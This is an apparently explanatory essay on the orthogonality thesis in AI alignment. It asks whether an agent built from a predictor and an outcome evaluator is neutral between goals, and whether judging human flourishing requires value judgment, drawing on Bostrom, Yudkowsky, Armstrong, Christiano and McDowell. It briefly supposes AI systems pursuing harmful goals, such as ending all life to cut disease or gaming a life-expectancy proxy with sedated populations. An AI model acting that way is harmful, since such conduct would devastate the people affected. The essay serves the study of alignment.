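# Whether judging that an outcome meets a human goal requires value judgment

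## How a predictor and a goal are combined into an agent

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on its ultimate goals. A brilliant machine could aim to cure disease or only to make paperclips. The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it implies that they can't count on a clever enough machine to work out what is good and then do it.

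One argument for the thesis describes how to build an agent from a system that only predicts what would follow from an action. A second part scores the predicted outcomes against a goal, and the agent takes the action with the best score. Changing the scoring part makes the same machine pursue a different goal. Critics object that this seems harder for a goal like human flourishing than for one like making paperclips. Judging whether people flourish in a described future seems to require understanding a great deal about human life, perhaps as much as the whole agent understands. Critics conclude that the scoring part is not a simple attachment, and that the method is less neutral between goals than it appears.

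### The thesis and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form: in principle, an agent could have almost any degree of intelligence and still pursue "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", deliberately leaving out wisdom and moral insight. He argues that even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would grasp, an agent might plan very well without being able to grasp them. His examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips. The paperclip goal has become the standard example, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*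 (2025) credits it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and in its founding statement Bostrom adds that possible does not mean easy. He notes that a very dim system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. He also notes that an agent may count as having a set of motivations only if they are integrated with its decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. He expects a machine with a simple goal to be easier to build than one with human-like values.

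The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a stronger version in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. The weak form says that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no defect or extra complication, and that "the agent is as tractable as the goal". Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble earning the money. They would work out how many paperclips different policies would produce and look for a policy that produces many. Both steps are questions of fact, and they would be the same for an unpaid machine with paperclips as its goal. For other goals, Yudkowsky replaces the paperclip count with an outcome-scoring function U. The agent's only difficulty is then finding policies whose consequences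 score high on U.

The strong form also excludes goals that no one could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The entry includes nice AIs only to the extent that there is a sense of "nice" in which a person offered a billion dollars to be nice to someone could say how to do it. Flourishing would have to meet the same condition. In the discussion under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that if orthogonality failed somewhere, it seemed much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. One reason the entry gives on his behalf is that developers may be able to supervise only goals that are direct functions of sense data.

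### Armstrong's oracle

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis only for goals "of feasible complexity". He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes "five planets worth of material to describe" or one where the agent needs "twenty years each time it checks what its goal is".

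Some AI designs make the thesis trivial. If a machine has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and separate machinery for maximising that number, a programmer can put in another function and leave the rest alone. But neural networks and human beings have no such detachable part, so Armstrong wants arguments that do not assume one. The best known of them uses an Oracle, by which he means a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, including questions about the likely results of a decision. It goes like this:

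1. Suppose that somebody can build an Oracle.
2. Suppose that somebody can also build an AI of merely human ability that has goal G.
3. The human-level AI goes through the actions open to it and asks the Oracle what each would lead to.
4. The Oracle reports the outcomes.
5. The human-level AI picks the action whose outcome best accomplishes G.
6. The two together make up a superintelligent AI with goal G.

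Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have goal G must therefore deny that Oracles are possible or reject one of the other steps. Armstrong finds it very odd to deny that Oracles are possible, because any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions anyway. It is unclear why only machines with certain goals would have that general skill.

The present dispute starts at step 5. The Oracle predicts what would happen but does not rank outcomes by G. The human-level AI, which has had goal G since step 2, ranks them. If G is flourishing, the argument starts with a machine that can already tell, about as well as a person can, which futures are good for people. This is not circular, because Armstrong argues separately that human-level AIs could have any goal that a human has had, most directly if engineers made a digital copy of a particular person's mind. But the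 argument takes a competent judge as given and shows only how to add superhuman foresight to it.

In another construction, Armstrong describes an AI in which one component makes the rest work for its goals by threatening them with punishment or erasure. He writes that this "gun wielder" "need not be particularly intelligent", because it only has to establish whether its goals are being met. That is fair if the goal is to make paperclips, but if the goal is flourishing, establishing whether it is being met is most of the problem. In his summary of the argument, Armstrong promises an AI with any "easily measurable goal", and in a footnote he sets aside the difficulties of measuring goals. These include the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol inside a program comes to stand for something outside it. So he has not overlooked the judging part, but he either restricts himself to goals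 that are easy to check or relies on a judge as good as a human.

### The formula and its three parts

The recipe fits on one line:

choose the action a that maximises E[U(w)] = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here w is a possible future, described in as much detail as the goal requires. P(w | a) is the probability that w would follow if the agent took action a, and U(w) is a score for how well w meets the goal. For each action, the agent multiplies the score of every possible future by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected value of U. It then takes the action with the highest expected value.

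The agent combines a predictor, an evaluator and a search. The predictor supplies P(w | a), the probability of each outcome given an action, without ranking outcomes by desirability. The evaluator takes a description of an outcome and returns a score, U(w). The search generates candidate actions and compares their expected scores. The search matters more than the formula suggests, because no machine can try every action, and a stronger search will find stranger outcomes for the evaluator to score.

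Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a formal version and a reason for scoring whole futures instead of the agent's own observations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes. An agent that scores its observations would use the box to show itself success. Hibbard's agent instead infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states of that model, weighting each state by its probability, so it gains nothing by fooling its own sensors.

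The drawback is that the designer has to define U before the agent has learned its model, so U starts as a specification that the agent must later match to something in the model it builds. The specification may consist of text, images, tables of numbers or almost anything else, and Hibbard lists people's health, wealth and happiness among the things it might pick out. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard demonstrates the method in two simple artificial environments, neither of which involves anything close to recognising happiness.

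The predictor is now a serious engineering proposal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the probability of statements from a fixed body of data. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. Any agency comes from separate code around it. The researchers note that the safety guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the same general design, warns that asking such a system for plans of action could bring back some agency and its risks.

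Bengio and colleagues keep their predictor out of moral disputes by entering a contested claim in the data as a report that somebody made it. It is either true or false that a certain person said "torture is wrong", whether or not the claim itself can be true. An evaluator can less easily avoid taking a position, because it has to return a score. Even for the guardrail in this design, which blocks an output when the predicted risk of harm is too high, someone must already have decided what counts as harm.

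### Paperclips, life expectancy, flourishing

Suppose the government of a small island can afford either a wire factory or a clinic. The predictor gives the factory a 90 per cent chance of making ten million paperclips a year and a 10 per cent chance of making none. Life expectancy stays at 74 either way. With the clinic, there are no paperclips and life expectancy rises to 77. These predictions don't depend on the goal.

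With paperclips as the goal, the factory scores nine million (0.9 × 10 million) and the clinic zero. The evaluator only has to find and count the paperclips in each described future. But a reader of Armstrong's online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, pointed out that a physical description of the world contains particles and no objects labelled "paperclip", so somebody has to specify how to get a paperclip count from a description of particles. That person has to decide, for example, whether a half-bent piece of wire counts, but the decision doesn't require a view about how people should live.

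With average life expectancy as the goal, the clinic wins by three years. The evaluator can be a short program that applies the death rates at each age to an imaginary group of newborns and averages the ages at which they die. The designer still has to decide whether to use this year's death rates or the rates that today's newborns will meet as they grow old, and whether an average is the right measure when it can hide a wide gap between rich and poor. Informed people disagree about these choices, and more data about the island will not settle them. Once the designer has chosen, scoring is mechanical, but it can still go badly wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI with the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases, which might conclude that the surest method is to end all life. Similarly, a life-expectancy evaluator would give a very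 high score to a population that machines kept alive for centuries under sedation. The arithmetic would be correct, but life expectancy is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want.

If the goal is human flourishing, the predictions given so far are not enough to produce a score. The clinic adds three years of life. The factory might bring jobs that keep young people from emigrating, but it might also pollute the river where everybody swims. An evaluator has to pick out which facts in a long description matter to how well the islanders' lives go, including facts nobody thought to list in advance, and weigh them against one another and across different people. It must also notice when a familiar sign of a good life, such as a high score on a satisfaction survey, does not mean that people are living well.

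Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no utility function can do this. Even a shopper with only two dozen criteria, he says, could not put an exact number on a product's elegance, or say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether the criteria simply add up. In open environments, interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate, and he concludes that any realistic utility function is uncomputable. If he is right, Armstrong's exclusion of goals that are too complex would apply to flourishing, and the thesis would not cover it.

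The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. The number of possible outcomes explodes, but the evaluator needs to score only those the search finds. People judge unfamiliar situations every day without a complete list of criteria or outcomes. Heylighen does make it plausible that nobody will write down U for flourishing as an explicit formula. He also believes that language models learn human values along with knowledge from their training text, which would be another way to get an evaluator.

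### Three senses of "value-laden"

Critics who call the flourishing evaluator value-laden may have any of three things in mind.

An evaluator is value-laden in content if it uses a concept that involves an evaluation. Unlike "paperclip", "flourishing" and "cruelty" are such concepts. Philosophers call them thick because they seem to describe and evaluate at once.

Judging whether an outcome meets a goal is value-laden by choice of standard if the scores depend on a choice between standards that informed people disagree about. This can happen even when the goal contains no evaluative word, as with life expectancy.

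A judgment is value-laden in motive if it involves a tendency to bring about what is judged good. The formula does not require the evaluator to have this tendency. U(w) is a number, and it affects action only when the search uses it to select one. Similarly, a dog show judge can say which terrier best fits the breed standard without wanting to own it. Some philosophical positions deny that moral judgment can be separated from motivation in this way. On the view that Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism", anyone who knows what is right is moved by that knowledge to do it.

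The arguments for and against the recipe concern different senses of "value judgment". The claim that judging flourishing takes as much intelligence as pursuing it is about content, specifically how much understanding the content requires. The claim that nobody can apply words like "flourishing" from a neutral standpoint is also about content at first, but in its strongest form it is about motive too. The reply that a system can know what people value without valuing it addresses only the part about motive. Even if people agreed about content and motive, they would still disagree about which standard to use.

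## The argument that judging flourishing takes as much intelligence as pursuing it

The objection to building an agent out of a predictor and an evaluator has no standard statement. The philosopher Steve Petersen comes closest to stating it in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He argues that programmers can't write a complex final goal into a machine in advance, so the machine has to learn it. He thinks that learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about what to aim for, and that ethics can enter into that reasoning. But he discusses whole agents and doesn't single out the evaluator, the part that scores outcomes. The version below is a reconstruction that combines his argument with claims by other writers, some of whom defend the orthogonality thesis and would reject the conclusion.

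1. A machine that combines a predictor with an evaluator pursues flourishing only if the evaluator scores futures correctly, including strange ones that nobody had in mind. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues for a similar claim about wishes.
2. A correct score depends on more considerations than anyone could list in advance. Yudkowsky, Petersen and Heylighen all hold some version of this.
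3. The evaluator therefore has to work out each score from a general understanding of human life. This adapts Petersen's claim that a machine must learn any complex goal.
4. Using that understanding takes the same abilities as pursuing flourishing. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, comes close to this. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is no add-on to intelligence: "it is intelligence".
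5. So the evaluator needs about as much intelligence as the agent it serves.
6. A part with that much intelligence is not neutral between goals.
7. So the recipe does not show that the same intelligence could go with any goal.

Everything down to the fifth line is about capability. Neutrality appears only in the sixth, and the lines above give it no support.

### The mother in the burning building

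Yudkowsky's essay describes an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man wants to use it to save his elderly mother from a burning building, which he can't enter because he uses a wheelchair. The device doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. The pump amounts to a perfect predictor and a perfect search with an evaluator that measures only distance.

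Ruling out explosions doesn't help much, because she could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The wish also left out burns and her state of mind. It would be better for a firefighter to lead her out than for a giant purple monster to seize her, though the monster would be better than the fire. Yudkowsky would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but he wouldn't swap another human life for hers. He asks whether it would matter if the other person were a convicted murderer, or if she had only eighteen months to live because of a terminal illness. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

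Yudkowsky thinks the complexity is finite. A brain is a finite object, so a finite message could describe every judgment its owner would make. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest such message the Kolmogorov complexity of those judgments. He gives no figure for this length but warns that it need not be small.

Length alone does not show that an evaluator needs intelligence, since a telephone directory is long but takes hardly any thought to use. But the essay also explains that a list of good and bad outcomes would not work, because each patch to the wish adds only one verdict and events can unfold in more ways than anyone could record. People don't have a stored verdict on blowing up buildings with their mothers inside. They foresee that the explosion would kill her, and they don't want her dead. An evaluator that can handle unforeseen cases has to judge them in a similar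 way, from what it understands about mothers, fires and dogs.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objects to readers who cite the essay as proof that he expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He writes that the complexity matters because so much has to go into a machine's goals. He accepts that human values take a long description, but still defends the orthogonality thesis.

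### What a forecast leaves to the evaluator

Suppose the island government has built its clinic, and the predictor describes life there fifteen years later. Average satisfaction is nine out of ten. The governor won the last election with 97 per cent of the vote. Divorce has almost disappeared, and daughters visit their elderly fathers every Sunday.

An evaluator that took these facts at face value would rate the island highly, but anyone who knows how elections work would worry about the 97 per cent figure and might wonder who reads the satisfaction surveys. Couples may stay together because they are happy, or because the clinic is the only large employer and dismisses people who leave their spouses. The daughters may be fond of their fathers, or they may need a signature on a pension form. The description also mentions no newspaper, strikes or complaints, and such omissions are easy to overlook.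 Even if all of this has an innocent explanation, the evaluator still has to weigh the security of the old against the boredom of the young.

An agent trying to make the islanders' lives go well would need the same insight before acting. Anything that can reliably tell a good island from a well-run prison already understands most of what that agent would need to understand about people.

The predictor could supply much of that understanding, though. Armstrong's Oracle answers questions, so it could report who reads the surveys and what would happen to a couple who divorced. The evaluator would still have to know which questions to ask and how to weigh the answers. That takes considerable ability, but less than a whole agent needs, because the evaluator doesn't have to devise a health policy or persuade anyone to vote for it, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The example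 shows that judging flourishing takes a lot of the same kind of intelligence as pursuing it, but it doesn't show that the two take equal amounts.

### Whether flourishing is too complex for the thesis

Armstrong excludes goals that are so complex that checking them cripples the agent. Flourishing probably isn't one of them. People with ordinary brains can judge how well a friend's life is going, so an evaluator with human skill wouldn't need a planet's worth of storage or years for each check. An evaluator able to judge every future that a superintelligence might find could need much more storage and time, though nobody knows how much.

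The capability argument does show that pursuing flourishing takes some minimum of intelligence, in line with Bostrom's caveat about very dim systems. A thermostat can't aim at flourishing because it can't tell flourishing from anything else, so for that goal the thesis is false at the lowest levels of intelligence. Armstrong's version doesn't depend on those levels. He reasons that an agent can always be made stupider, so the real claim is that highly intelligent agents can have any given goal. He is wrong that an agent can always be made stupider and still pursue flourishing, since it may become too dull to recognise the goal, but this doesn't undermine his claim about highly intelligent agents.

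Arbital's entry on orthogonality gives two practical reasons to care about the thesis. It supports the hope that people can build a nice AI, and it is a reason to expect that if they get it wrong, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. If flourishing turned out to be too complex for the thesis to cover, that would undermine the first reason but not the second, because paperclips would be as easy to count as before.

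It would also strengthen a complaint that Anton Geraschenko (2016) made in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the Arbital entry. He suspected that people defend the thesis in a form that is "true-but-useless" and then rely on a form that is useful but implausible. One of his examples was an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders had told him that such circular preferences don't count as goals. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments that rely on orthogonality don't need them, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. Yudkowsky could not give that reply if the excluded goal were flourishing.

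### Christiano's doubt about human values

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how confident to be in the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky was 99 per cent confident. He proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99 per cent confidence was much too high even if the bar were 50 per cent efficiency, although he would call the thesis very likely at that level. He added that the thesis also has to hold for goals other than paperclips, and that it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

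One of his reasons for doubt is that a system may be unable to run large general-purpose computations and bring in its goal only at the end, because the goal may have to shape the smaller steps too. Systems with complex goals would then have to do at least slightly more work. A designer could shorten a complex goal by pointing to it, for example by telling the system to want whatever is written in a certain envelope, but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals. The evaluator would also still have to open the envelope, understand the contents and compare them with the world.

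Christiano then estimated how much would be lost through a small handicap. In his toy model, two projects race, the more productive one takes over the world, and productivity varies at random by about a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent disadvantage would still win about 48 per cent of the time. After allowing for his other views, he put the loss at perhaps tenths of a percent and called it "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

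His comment therefore supports only the claim that human values may be a more demanding goal than paperclips. He did not argue that a judge of human values must be as intelligent as the agent it serves, or that such a judge would favour good goals. He also thought his examples mattered less than the general point that "we really don't know what's going on here".

### From capable to not neutral

Suppose the objection is right about capability, and the evaluator understands human life as well as the wisest person on the island. If a programmer makes the agent pick the action with the lowest expected score instead of the highest, the agent will act like a sadist, and the evaluator's insight into what makes lives go well will make it more effective at harming people. Petersen mentions a similar figure, the philosopher Allan Gibbard's thoroughly coherent Caligula, who seeks to maximise suffering.

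No evaluator, however simple, is equally usable for every goal, because the evaluator is where the recipe puts the goal. A critic could object that an evaluator of flourishing is useless for making paperclips, but a paperclip counter is also useless for pursuing flourishing. The recipe requires only that the predictor and the search work with whichever evaluator the designer installs. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that two minds extremely good at predicting the world will probably make similar predictions, but two extremely good at steering it will often steer to different destinations. Pinker rejects most of Yudkowsky's worries about AI, yet he agrees that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". He can hold that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence without concluding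 that intelligence picks the goals.

The critic must also assume that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Leonard Dung writes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of orthogonality would have to hold this. Müller and Cannon (2021) offer some support for it. They argue that the usual case for AI as an existential risk relies on two notions of intelligence. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. Dung reports that they add that even humans can reconsider their goals and ask whether those goals are morally defensible. But people can reconsider a goal without giving it up, as many smokers have done with smoking.

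*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that intelligence involves taking a goal as given, while wisdom involves judging whether the goal deserves pursuit. It cites orthogonality as a reason for separating them, so it gives people who doubt orthogonality little reason to change their minds.

Petersen argues in more detail that capability leads to ethics. He starts with a puzzle that he credits to Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, that reason depends on some further standard, which must have been the real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard, since coherence can guide reasoning without being a goal itself. He argues that a machine that can copy itself will see no sharp line between its future selves and its other successors, and by the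 same logic, none between its own goals and those of its makers or anyone else. It would try to make all these goals cohere, which he thinks is close to ethical reasoning. Such a paperclip maximiser would work out why its makers wanted paperclips and aim for useful ones.

Each step is open to doubt, and Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also concedes that the argument may not apply to simple goals. A designer could define a paperclip as one shape in one alloy to a fixed tolerance, and the machine might then have nothing left to learn about its goal. Any such definition, however arbitrary, is enough for the orthogonality thesis, but an equally precise definition of flourishing is liable to leave out what mattered. The premise therefore applies better to goals that are already humane than to the simple goals people fear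 a machine might pursue.

Heylighen's candidate for the missing premise is that values act as filters, picking out the parts of the world that deserve attention. An agent that first built a complete, value-neutral model and then evaluated everything in it would never finish. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows about 4 × 10^88 sequences. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a similar worry about the part of an agent that estimates the state of the world. Countless arrangements of particles look like the same chair, so that part has to ignore most differences, and which ones it can ignore seems to depend on the agent's goals.

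If they are right, the predictor is not neutral either, and a designer who swaps the evaluator may also have to retrain the predictor. That would make goals harder to change, but it wouldn't favour good ones. A paperclip maximiser needs a filter that picks out steel and wire, and neither writer shows that such a filter is harder to build than one for flourishing. Heylighen would point to language models, which he thinks absorb human values along with knowledge. But he also observes that a model's answers to different prompts can seem to imply inconsistent values, which is roughly what one would expect of a part that can serve many goals.

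## The argument that words like "flourishing" cannot be applied from a neutral standpoint

A designer can attach an evaluator to a machine that helps people or to one that hurts them, however much the evaluator understands about human life. A second argument comes from moral philosophers who question whether anyone could have that understanding from a neutral standpoint. They argue that nobody can tell where words like "cruel" and "tactful" apply without seeing things, at least in imagination, as people who care about cruelty and tact see them. If "flourishing" works the same way, the ability to judge it might come only with a particular outlook on life. Most of the philosophers who developed this argument wanted to know whether moral judgments can be true, and they were not thinking about machines.

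### Thick and thin concepts

If a woman tells a friend that her new boss is bad, the friend learns that she disapproves of him but not what he does. If she says that he is cruel, the friend also learns that he makes people suffer. Philosophers call concepts like good, bad, right and wrong thin, and concepts like cruel, generous, rude and tactful thick. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Someone who calls a plan brutal usually gives a reason not to carry it out, but can be mistaken about the plan. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. An accusation of infidelity evaluates what a person did, but the accuser has to withdraw it if that person turns out not to have broken any agreement.

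*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) reports that Williams first heard from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot, in a 1950s seminar, that people might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept unless they shared the interest behind it. In 1958 Foot argued that anyone who agrees that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect can't consistently deny that it is rude. Since calling a remark rude condemns it, a value judgment would then follow from a plain description.

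R. M. Hare objected that similar reasoning would let us move from a fact about someone's nationality to contempt for them, because the language contains slurs for people of that nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point with "lewd". A person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. But refusing to call the dance lewd does not prove that it isn't. Foot had pointed out that a dried plum is still a prune even if somebody dislikes the word.

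If Foot is right, an evaluator could sometimes reach a verdict from the facts by knowing what a word means. The argument that matters most for "flourishing" is instead meant to show that, for some evaluative words, no neutral description picks out exactly the things they apply to.

Philosophers usually illustrate thick concepts with virtues and vices, but flourishing is plausibly one too. Calling a woman flourishing means that her life is going well, and suggests that she is active, growing and using her abilities. Winning the lottery yesterday would not be enough. But a monk and a mother of six can both flourish, so we learn less about a person from hearing that she is flourishing than from hearing that she is tactful. Roberts suggests that thickness comes in degrees, and that a concept is thicker the narrower the range of things it can apply to. Flourishing would then fall somewhere between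 good and tactful. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that notions of particular virtues contain a reference to "Good" or "Wellbeing" as their ultimate standard, which would put flourishing near the thin end. The argument does not depend on how thick flourishing is. Roberts points out that John McDowell, who gave the argument its best-known form, meant it to cover evaluative concepts in general and never distinguished thick ones from thin ones.

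### McDowell's outsider

McDowell set out the argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Non-cognitivists hold that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, and not beliefs that could be true or false. McDowell thought that this committed them to splitting the use of any evaluative word into two parts. A person who calls an act kind would first notice some feature that the act has whatever anyone thinks of it, and would then respond to that feature with approval. McDowell called this separation "disentangling" and argued against it roughly as follows:

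1. Suppose that competence with "tactful" divides into noticing a neutral feature and having a favourable attitude towards it.
2. Then the neutral feature alone settles which actions people call tactful.
3. An outsider who learned to spot the feature could therefore predict which new actions a community would call tactful, "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration".
4. It is hard to believe that an outsider could do this for every evaluative word.
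5. So for some of these words, the separation is probably impossible.

A visitor to the island with the new clinic wants to learn how the islanders use the word "tactful". They apply it to a man who slips out of a conversation without drawing attention to himself, so the visitor writes down that tact means being unobtrusive. At dinner, a guest is about to ask the governor how his wife is, not knowing that she left him that morning. A woman interrupts loudly with a story, and everyone later praises her tact. The visitor changes the rule to say that tact means preventing embarrassment. The next week, the islanders call a doctor tactful for gently telling a man something deeply embarrassing before he hears it from his neighbours. A visitor who understood why the islanders want to spare one another's feelings might have predicted all three uses of the word.

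The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which rests on intuition. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes Hare's denial of this step. Hare imagined a hard-bitten man who does not value kindness but has learned which qualities other people call kind. When he meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that they will call that person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes there is a neutral set of qualities from which the man can extrapolate, which is what McDowell doubted. Blomberg still thinks the argument is weak, and describes the two sides as stuck with different intuitions. But he puts the burden of proof on Hare, whose view requires every thick concept to be separable into description and evaluation, so that a single exception would be enough for McDowell.

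### Shapelessness

McDowell explained the visitor's trouble by suggesting that tactful actions may have nothing in common except that they are tactful. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it covers share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms.

Shapelessness involves more than the lack of a neutral word. Somebody could invent a neutral word for exactly the actions that count as tactful, but McDowell thought that people might be able to learn it only by first learning "tactful". Shapelessness also involves more than physical variety. A whale and a wasp have very different bodies, and it would be hopeless to define "animal" by listing arrangements of particles, but Roberts notes that being an animal is itself something non-evaluative that all animals have in common.

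McDowell still allowed for value to depend on the facts through what philosophers call supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one interruption was tactful and another was not, the two cases must also have differed in some other way, perhaps because the second guest was only going to ask about the weather. But the principle doesn't imply that all tactful interruptions have some neutral feature in common.

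Roberts argues that if tact is shapeless, two actions can be identical in themselves but differ in tact because of their surroundings, so only a match between entire worlds guarantees a match in value. The evaluator's function U(w) scores whole futures, so it could still give every future the right score even if flourishing is shapeless. But shapelessness rules out a useful general rule, stated in neutral terms, for working out the score. Yudkowsky worried that a full description of human values would be very long. If McDowell is right, a designer could write out a million correct verdicts and still find no neutral principle that connects them.

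The evidence for shapelessness is thin, though. Roberts observes that McDowell never argued that evaluative concepts are shapeless, only that supervenience leaves the possibility open, and she finds no decisive argument on either side. Some critics argue that people could not learn a concept whose instances shared no pattern. There might also be a pattern that nobody has found yet. People used the word "water" correctly for centuries before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that an evaluative word could in principle likewise have a neutral equivalent that speakers could not find by thinking about what the word means.

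### Putnam on cruelty

Hilary Putnam used the argument to attack the idea of a sharp line between facts and values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he concluded that the factual and evaluative sides of a word like "cruel" are too entangled to separate. He considered the suggestion that the descriptive part of "cruel" is "causes deep suffering". That description would include surgeons before anaesthesia, who caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel. It would also leave out somebody who led a gifted young person into debauchery to keep them from fulfilling their talent, which Putnam thought could be extremely cruel even if the victim never felt any obvious pain.

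Separating the predictor from the evaluator seems to require a line like the one he attacked. If "the next governor will be cruel" is both a factual forecast and a criticism, either part could produce it. That would blur the division, but it would not determine what the machine does with the forecast.

Roberts also doubts that thick concepts alone could abolish the distinction between fact and value. She sees no obstacle to accepting that "cruel" can't be split into parts while holding that all judgments that something is cruel are false, a position philosophers call an error theory.

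### Putting the evaluation inside the analysis

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept McDowell's most plausible premise, that nobody can tell where the morally interesting thick words apply without making some evaluations. But they deny that this makes the words impossible to analyse. In their view, McDowell, Williams and Putnam considered only one kind of analysis, in which a neutral description picks out all the cases and an evaluation is then added. This analysis might work for a slur, which picks out people by nationality and adds contempt. Elstein and Hurka offer two other patterns of analysis for more interesting words.

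In the first pattern, the description gives only the general type of feature that matters. Suppose one person thinks that a just distribution of happiness is an equal one, and another thinks that people should get what they deserve. They seem to disagree about justice rather than merely use the word in different senses. Elstein and Hurka suggest that when either person calls a distribution just, they mean that it has some features, as a distribution, that make it good and would make any distribution good. The word's meaning does not specify these features, but it does exclude some uses. For example, someone who called helping a stranger "distributively just" would be misusing the term.

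In the second pattern, the description itself contains an evaluation. Elstein and Hurka analyse a courageous act, roughly, as one that is good because the agent accepts harm or danger for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous, while a man who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. An observer has to know that Greek civilisation was worth more than a nickel to tell them apart. Integrity similarly requires sticking to a project that is important enough, so a man who carries on building his beer-mat collection while the Nazis rise to power does not show integrity.

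They also use the second pattern to answer Putnam. They treat cruelty as causing something bad out of a desire for it or indifference to it. The surgeons neither wanted their patients' pain nor were indifferent to it, so they were not cruel. The person who ruins a young talent deliberately causes something bad, or at least the loss of something very good, and so is cruel even if the victim feels no pain.

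These analyses weaken the claim that fact and value can't be separated, but they don't give a designer a neutral checklist. Applied to flourishing, the first pattern would be roughly that a life flourishes if it is good because of some features it has as a life, and those features would make any life good. An evaluator with that definition still has to find out which features make a life good, so although the definition separates evaluation from description, applying it depends almost entirely on evaluation.

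### What an unsplittable concept would require

Roberts agrees that McDowell's argument about the outsider does not defeat every attempt to separate thick concepts into descriptive and evaluative parts. It works only against analyses that give the word a neutral equivalent, which an outsider could follow. In other analyses, such as Elstein and Hurka's first, the word's meaning does not specify the relevant features. A complete set of neutral features may still determine where the word applies, but an outsider would be very unlikely to find it without making the same evaluations as insiders.

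It also fails if the same neutral feature counts for or against something depending on the context, with no rule for when it does. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gave the example of people who use the word "fat" with a sneer, but might not sneer when they use it about Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him so much. An outsider who could tell exactly who was fat would still not know who would get the sneer, even though the sneer and the description are plainly separate.

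Roberts argues that someone who holds that a concept like tactful can't be split must believe more than that it is shapeless, since some analyses that split the concept can accept shapelessness too. They must also deny that all tactful actions must share even one neutral feature. Above all, they must hold that calling an action tactful evaluates it without calling it good in any respect. Whether a particular tactful action is good, bad or neither would depend on the case.

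She also accepts holism, the view that a feature that makes one action tactful may make another tactless, and particularism. In this debate, particularism means that there are no true and useful general principles about what an action must be like to be tactful. On this view, people have to judge each case individually.

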